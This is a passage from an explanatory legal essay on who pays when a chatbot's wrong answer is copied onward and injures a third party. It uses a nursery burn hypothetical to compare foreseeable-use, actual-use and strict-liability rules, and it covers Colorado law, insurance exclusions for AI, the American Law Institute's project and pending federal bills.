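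The participants also differed from typical jurors. All had at least a bachelor's degree and a long record of completing online studies, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey dropped out. They read one paragraph per story and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and argue with one another. Every story had only one user between the AI and the harm. Nobody yet knows how jurors assign the AI's share when it could go to a forwarder who never mentioned the AI or an editor who never knew about it.

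### Colorado's rule for discrimination cases

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, approved in May 2026, requires courts to divide fault between developers and deployers according to their relative fault (section 6-1-1707). It replaces the state's earlier AI act and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

The section applies only to lawsuits for unlawful discrimination under state law. The discrimination must arise from a "consequential decision" about a person that the AI materially influenced, in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. If an employer in Denver buys software that scores job applicants, and the scores unlawfully disadvantage older people, a rejected applicant could sue both the employer and the developer. The court might put 40% of the fault on the developer and 60% on the employer.

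The section neither creates joint and several liability nor changes existing law on it. Courts may reduce an applicant's damages for the applicant's own fault only if other law already allows it. The developer is liable only if the employer used the software in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to.

Dee's case falls outside the section because nobody made a decision about her and she doesn't allege discrimination. Most general chatbots are outside it too, if nobody markets them for such decisions and their terms of use forbid that use. Even if an official rejected someone's housing application based on a forwarded chatbot answer, the section probably wouldn't help divide the blame.

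### Contract terms and people who never signed them

Companies often agree in advance how to divide losses among themselves. According to SCL, the UKJT expects contracts between developers, hosts and users to contain warranties, limits on liability and indemnities. An indemnity is a promise to reimburse someone for a loss, including what they have to pay other people.

Suppose Ana's terms of use require her to indemnify the developer against claims arising from anything she does with the chatbot's answers. Dee recovers 30,000 from the developer, which then demands that sum from Ana. Ana, whom the juror thought 5% at fault, would then pay 35,000 in total. English courts can refuse to enforce an unfair term against a consumer, and this one looks open to that challenge. A company that had bought the same service for its business would find the term harder to avoid.

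Dee never agreed to the indemnity, so the developer still owes her 30,000 even if Ana can't reimburse the developer. Similarly, a clause that limits the developer's liability to the price of a subscription may stop Ana from claiming more, but it does not bind Dee, or the nursery when it seeks a contribution.

Colorado restricts indemnities too, in the same narrow class of cases. A contract term is void if it makes a developer or a deployer pay for the other's part in unlawful discrimination. There is an exception for a developer that gave the deployer the required documentation, if the deployer then used the software for a purpose it was not meant for. Both companies may still buy insurance.

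### Insurance policies that exclude AI

Whether the nursery can pay 50,000, let alone 100,000, probably depends on its liability insurance. Many American insurers build their policies from standard forms written by Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes the broadest, which removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation.

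Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the form for product liability policies, removes coverage for bodily injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as any system trained on data that can create content such as text. The exclusion applies regardless of who used the AI or whether the policyholder knew about it.

If the nursery's general policy has the broad exclusion, its insurer will argue that Dee's injury arose out of a chatbot's answer. The nursery will reply that it arose out of an unread label and a closed room. American courts often read "arising out of" broadly, as requiring only some causal link, but they also tend to read exclusions narrowly. According to Alana McMullin, an insurance-dispute lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal, no leading case yet shows how courts will interpret the AI exclusions. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects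 disputes over the phrase "arising out of".

Other wordings would treat the nursery differently. Dubose and Van Houten (2026), in *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, quote an exclusion for claims involving the use of generative AI "by the insured". They consider it very broad, but the nursery would have a good argument that it doesn't apply, since Ana used the chatbot and nobody at the nursery did. The insurer Berkley has an exclusion that applies when a policyholder fails to spot AI content produced by somebody else, which is very nearly what the nursery did. But Berkley designed it for policies covering directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans, not for the kind that pays for a child's burns.

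It is unclear how common these exclusions are. In July 2026 a Verisk executive who had helped write the standard forms did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force by late August, and no replacement cover from state-licensed insurers. Some British insurers are instead writing AI cover expressly into their policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

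If the nursery's insurance has an exclusion, proving that a chatbot wrote the ratio would bring in a developer that can certainly pay, but it would also give the insurer a reason to refuse. Under several liability, with the AI's share on the developer, Dee would gain the developer's 30,000 but might lose the nursery's 50,000. Under joint and several liability, she could collect the whole 100,000 from the developer, which would then bear the risk that the nursery's insurer refuses to pay.

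## Foreseeable use or actual use as the test of liability

Those percentages apply only if the chatbot company is liable to Dee. It had no particular reason to think that an answer about Ana's patio would reach a nursery, so its liability depends on which uses of an answer count. A foreseeable-use rule makes a company liable only for uses that a reasonable person in its position would have expected, while an actual-use rule makes it liable for the uses people made of its output, expected or not. Negligence law in England and the United States follows the first rule, and the second is a proposal for reform.

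Either rule can also require that the company was careless. If the law requires neither foreseeable use nor carelessness, liability is strict. Dee must always prove that Cara relied on the ratio.

| Rule | Which uses count | Must the company have been careless? | Dee's claim against the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable use | Those a reasonable company would have expected | Yes | Arguable |
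| Categorical foreseeability | Any that lead to a broad kind of harm, fixed in advance | Yes | Likely to reach a jury |
| Liability after notice | Expected uses, and others once the company knows of them | Yes | Still only arguable, since nobody had told the company |
| Actual use with fault | All | Yes | Succeeds if careless testing caused the wrong ratio |
| Strict liability for the company that profits | All | No | Succeeds if the wrong ratio caused the injury |

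### The case for foreseeable use

The main argument for foreseeability is fairness, because people can guard only against what they can expect. Abungu quotes Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, who wrote in 1881 that the law excuses an act if the person, even with due care, could not have foreseen any harm from it. Rane points out in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that the test also obliges people to think through the consequences of what they do, including how others will react.

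Fairness is a much stronger reason to protect Ana than to protect the company. She posted one tip, and few people would post anything if they had to pay for whatever strangers later did with it. A company that gives millions of answers does not need to foresee Dee in particular, because it can expect a certain number of injuries a year and cover them in its prices. But it can estimate that number only for uses it knows about, and it has no record of what happens after somebody copies the text. An actual-use rule is therefore easier to justify if it applies to companies but not to private individuals.

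In *Ultramares*, Cardozo feared unlimited claims from unlimited people. That objection applies fully to a test of actual use when the loss is only money. Abungu's proposal meets most of it by limiting the rule to bodily injury, so Dee could recover for her burns but the nursery could not recover the grant it missed.

Ramakrishnan's more AI-specific reason for preferring negligence to strict liability is that general-purpose models benefit many people who never pay the developer. If the developer had to pay for every harm and got no credit for those benefits, it would offer less. The company could avoid claims like Dee's by refusing all questions about chemicals, but people who had lost the label would then have one less place to ask. Under negligence, a court can take that loss into account and decide that answering was reasonable despite the errors.

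But Dee received none of the benefit. It seems wrong to make a burned child bear the cost of a service that helps other people with their patios when the company could spread that cost among its users.

### The case for actual use

Compensation is the simplest argument for actual use. Dee's burns are the same whether or not anybody could have foreseen her injury, and she had no chance to protect herself.

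Making the company pay may be an expensive way to help Dee. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argues in work summarised by the American Law Institute that the usual case for strict liability leaves out how much it would raise the cost of compensating people through insurance. A health insurer or a public health service can pay for Dee's treatment without finding out who wrote the ratio. A liability insurer usually pays only after lawyers have traced the text through Ana, Ben and the nursery. That is a strong argument for better health cover, but health cover alone would give the company no reason to correct the ratio.

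The company also knows more about its users than anybody else does. It can see which questions are common and which answers go wrong in tests. Rane's paradox is that the people best placed to foresee harmful AI behaviour currently have the least incentive to look for it. A foreseeability test can make this worse. Courts hold companies to what they should have known, but a claimant has to show what a proper investigation would have found, which is harder if the company never studied questions about household chemicals. Under an actual-use rule, a company's failure to investigate would not be a defence.

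An actual-use rule would not remove the incentive entirely. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and a company that paid for every harm would still prefer claimants not to see its test results. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' safety work before any harm occurs. These checks would help with the wrong ratio, which a tester could find, but less with the handbook, which neither the company nor the tester would see.

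Another worry is that the maker of a general-purpose chatbot could defend itself by saying that it had no particular use in mind. On that reasoning, a company would be liable for fewer harms as its product became able to do more.

The best reply is that even a general product has many foreseeable uses. Whether this reply succeeds depends on how broadly a judge describes the harm, and Abungu would settle that question in advance.

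### Abungu's fixed categories

People often complain that nobody can predict what a modern AI system will do, and Abungu blames the developers. Engineers define a component by its inputs and outputs and leave out other details, a practice called abstraction. The designer of a coffee machine, for example, specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, but not where the water comes from. AI developers similarly specify a goal and let training find a way to reach it. They could build simpler systems whose reasoning a person can follow, such as decision trees, but they prefer complex networks because these are more accurate. Abungu argues that a company that accepts unpredictability in exchange for accuracy should not be able to use unpredictability as a defence.

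Abungu argues that developers chose the complexity that makes their models opaque, in answer to the possible objection that nobody chose the opacity. Developers also spend heavily on research into how their models work, but Abungu regards this as a late repair that still comes second to performance. The fact that the whole industry builds models this way does not help them either, because American courts have held that an industry's normal practice can be careless.

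The argument is weaker on the alternatives. No decision tree could hold a conversation about Ana's patio, so the company's choice was between an unpredictable chatbot and no chatbot. Abungu gives a good reason why people who choose an activity with unpredictable accidents should pay for them, which is close to the traditional argument for strict liability.

Abungu's proposal is much more modest than strict liability because it changes only the duty stage, where a judge can end a case before a jury hears it. Abungu describes three approaches among American states. Courts in Oregon effectively presume that harm was foreseeable, courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty but can deny it for reasons of public policy, and courts in New York examine the particular facts. Abungu would leave the Oregon approach alone and allow policy exceptions in states like Iowa only in extraordinary cases, such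 as serious threats to national security.

In states like New York, Abungu would replace the factual inquiry with a fixed category. A developer's duty would cover any personal injury that results from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment of its autonomous agent. (A misaligned system pursues something other than what people intended.)

Suppose an AI agent that schedules operations moves a heart patient down the list by mistake, and the patient dies. In New York, the developer could argue that nobody could have predicted this particular scheduling error, and might win without a trial. Under Abungu's category, the death is a personal injury caused by a malfunction, so the case continues. The family must still prove carelessness, and the jury can find that the death was not a foreseeable result of it.

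Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, two tort scholars, object to removing foreseeability from the duty stage. They think a duty to prevent unforeseeable injuries asks too much of people and is unlikely to make anyone more careful. Abungu replies that foreseeability still limits liability at the later stages, and that companies could respond with general precautions, such as using more transparent models. Abungu also thinks the fear of harming innovation is overstated, because the category is narrow and careful developers can still win.

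The proposal covers agents that act with little or no human oversight, so it does not cover Dee's case, where the chatbot only answered a question and three people then decided what to do with the answer. Courts could extend the proposal's reasoning to the wrong ratio, because the company chose a system whose errors it cannot predict. Extending it to the missing words "outdoors only" would be harder, because the company's design did not make Ben unpredictable.

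### Liability once the company knows

Another compromise is to make a company liable for an unexpected use only after it learns of that use. If a parent had told the company that a nursery was printing the ratio in its handbook, the company could no longer call the use unforeseen and would have to correct the answer or warn people. Defamation law already makes liability depend on notice in a similar way in some cases.

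This rule is fair to companies because they always have a chance to act. It is hard on the first victim, whose harm may be how the company learns of the use. A company might also prefer not to hear about new uses, so the rule works only if the company has some obligation to look for them.

Rane's proposals would create such an obligation. Courts would presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour, and that people should not use AI for decisions with a significant possibility of harm. A company could rebut these presumptions by publishing full analyses of how its model behaves and having independent testers test it on a representative sample of its actual uses. It would also have to provide data and code that others can verify, and review any new use of a model it had approved for a different purpose.

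Under this approach, the company would have to investigate actual uses without automatically being liable for all of them. Its sample would probably come mostly from chat logs, which would include patio questions but not nursery handbooks. That might have been enough in Dee's case, because a tester who corrected the ratio for patios would also have protected the children.

### Strict liability for the company that profits

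The strictest version of the actual-use rule makes the company pay even if it was careful, on the ground that whoever profits from AI should bear the cost of the injuries it causes. The EU's new product liability directive can also make a careful company pay, but it requires a defect and considers only reasonably foreseeable use.

Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, doubts that much new law is needed, arguing that most harm from AI results from corporate failures in design, testing, warning or supervision, which existing law can reach. One of the few gaps is unforeseeable harm that happens even though everyone took reasonable care. That gap looks wider once we consider what a claimant must prove. If careful testing would have cut the dangerous answers only from 5% to 3%, Dee loses her negligence claim even though the company was careless.

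The phrase "the company that profits" is also imprecise. The chatbot company may have earned nothing from Ana's free account, while the nursery charged fees and used the handbook in its business.

The rule also has a problem with edited text. Suppose the chatbot's ratio had been right for a patio and dangerous only indoors, and Ben had cut the warning. Read literally, the rule would make the company pay for a correct answer. To work, it would need an exception for text that someone made dangerous by editing it, and the court would again have to consider the effect of Ben's two words.

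### What each rule does to a company's decisions

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the choice of rule can affect safety. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and a wrong answer costs 100 each time someone acts on it. On average, direct users act on each answer 0.5 times, and later readers who receive a copy act on it 0.3 times. The company can halve the error rate by spending 0.6 per answer.

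| Per answer | Direct users | Later readers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times somebody acts on it | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Expected loss with 2% errors | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Expected loss with 1% errors | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Saving from the fix | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

A company that is liable only to direct users will not pay 0.6 to save 0.5. If it is liable for all uses, it will pay 0.6 to save 0.8, and society is better off by 0.2 per answer.

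The same comparison can decide whether the company was negligent. Following *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), American judges often find it negligent to skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Under this test, skipping the fix was reasonable if a court counts only the harm to direct users, but negligent if it also counts the harm to later readers.

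Now suppose that forwarders can, with little effort, catch 80% of the errors before they reach later readers. The fix then saves later readers only 0.06 instead of 0.3, so the total saving falls to 0.56, less than the 0.6 the fix costs. A company liable for every use would rightly leave the error rate alone, because the forwarders' checks already prevent most of the harm to later readers.

"Cheaply" here means for less than 0.28 per answer. With the fix and no checks, each answer costs 0.6 for the fix plus 0.8 in remaining losses, or 1.4. With checks and no fix, the losses are 1.0 for direct users plus 0.12 for later readers, or 1.12, so checking is the better choice if it costs less than the difference. If each later use needs its own check, a single check can cost up to about 0.93, which in pounds is about four minutes of work at £14 an hour. A manager who checks a handbook page once for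 fifty readers can justify spending far longer.

So the better rule depends on who can check most easily. When that is the people who forward the text, they need a reason to check. If the company alone were liable for every use, Ben and the nursery would have less reason to look at the bottle. An actual-use rule should therefore make the company liable alongside them.

Forwarders may not catch 80% of the errors. In this example, the fix is worth its cost unless they catch more than two-thirds. The documented cases came to light because checks had failed, so they cannot show how often checks succeed. But forwarders who don't know that an AI wrote the text are unlikely to catch two-thirds of its errors.

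The example also exaggerates the difference between the two rules, because a court would probably treat many later uses as foreseeable. The company will pay for the fix if it is liable for more than a third of the later losses, so it would make the same decision whether a court counted half of them or all of them.

That threshold of a third applies to lawsuits as well. An actual-use rule has little effect if most later victims never find out where the text came from. If every harmed direct user recovers their loss but only one harmed later reader in four does, the company expects the fix to save it 0.5 from direct users and 0.075 from later readers, which is less than the fix costs. Good records and watermarks may therefore influence the company as much as the wording of the rule.

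The model leaves out differences in how serious the harm is. If the loss to a later reader is 200 instead of 100, perhaps because copies reach children, the fix saves 0.62 even when forwarders catch 80% of the errors, so it is again worth paying for. The model also leaves out the mistakes that forwarders make, as Ben did.

The largest omission is the value of correct answers. If each correct answer is worth 5 to a later reader who acts on it, later readers gain 1.47 per answer (0.98 × 0.3 × 5) and lose 0.6. A company that has to pay for the losses but cannot charge for the gains may stop answering, even though the answers do more good than harm. This example illustrates Ramakrishnan's objection, which is most serious for strict liability because a careful company would still pay for the remaining errors. Under a negligence rule that counted all uses, the company would pay for the fix and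 then owe nothing for errors that no reasonable precaution would have prevented.

### The American Law Institute's project

The American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* is the project most likely to influence American judges on these questions, but it is still at an early stage. Its reporters, the scholars who write the drafts, are Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan. Its advisers include judges, lawyers for injured people, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Only members and participants can read the drafts.

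The institute chose to write principles because there were too few AI cases to summarise in a restatement. *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), the law firm Ballard Spahr's account of an interview with Geistfeld, describes the aim as working out "what existing law, properly adapted to this new technology, would require". The interview also covered how courts might divide liability among model developers, deployers, the firms that build models into other products, and end users. Ballard Spahr expects courts to face these issues long before the final volume appears.

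The American Law Institute's Council, which approves drafts, discussed six projects other than the one on AI in January 2026, according to the institute's *January 2026 Council Meeting Update* (2026). The institute scheduled a meeting of the AI project's advisers and interested members for 30 October to consider another preliminary draft. No approved text had appeared by early December.

The project seems unlikely to produce a pure actual-use rule. It builds on existing law, Ramakrishnan defends negligence, and Geistfeld criticises the usual case for strict liability. The project also covers only bodily injury and property damage, so its principles could help Dee but not Eli, whose claim is for defamation, or the nursery that missed its grant.

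### Bills in Congress

The most developed federal bill on compensation is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced on 29 September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue under federal law for harm they cause. People could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, breaking an express promise, or selling an unreasonably dangerous product. PolicyRisk, a service that tracks bills, reports that claimants would still have to show proximate cause, so the bill does not adopt an actual-use rule. But it would let a court infer a defect from some incidents, much as Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would let a jury consider carelessness.

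Under the bill, deployers would be liable mainly if they substantially changed a system or intentionally misused it. They could ask a court to dismiss the claim against them if the developer was available and able to pay, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. The bill would also apply to harm from before it became law if the victim sued afterwards, which the firm thinks raises questions of fairness. Ben and the nursery changed only a copy of the text, so these rules for deployers would not apply to them.

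The bill gained two more sponsors in March 2026, but PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists it as still in the Senate Judiciary Committee. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated on 3 August, listed only one of the AI bills it follows as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which concerns intimate images published without consent.

Another Senate proposal, the Trump America AI Act, would require AI developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The March 2026 discussion draft would override some state rules on AI but let states give people more protection.

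Senators also discussed a duty of care in September. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes talks about letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. If only the government could enforce that duty, Dee could not use it to recover the cost of treatment. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the negotiators' draft would also override state AI laws. If those included state liability rules, claimants could be worse off.

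Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill in October that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's support for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

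The other is Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Dee is a third party in the ordinary sense because she never used the chatbot, but the draft concerns harm that AI agents cause, and the chatbot only wrote an answer. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.
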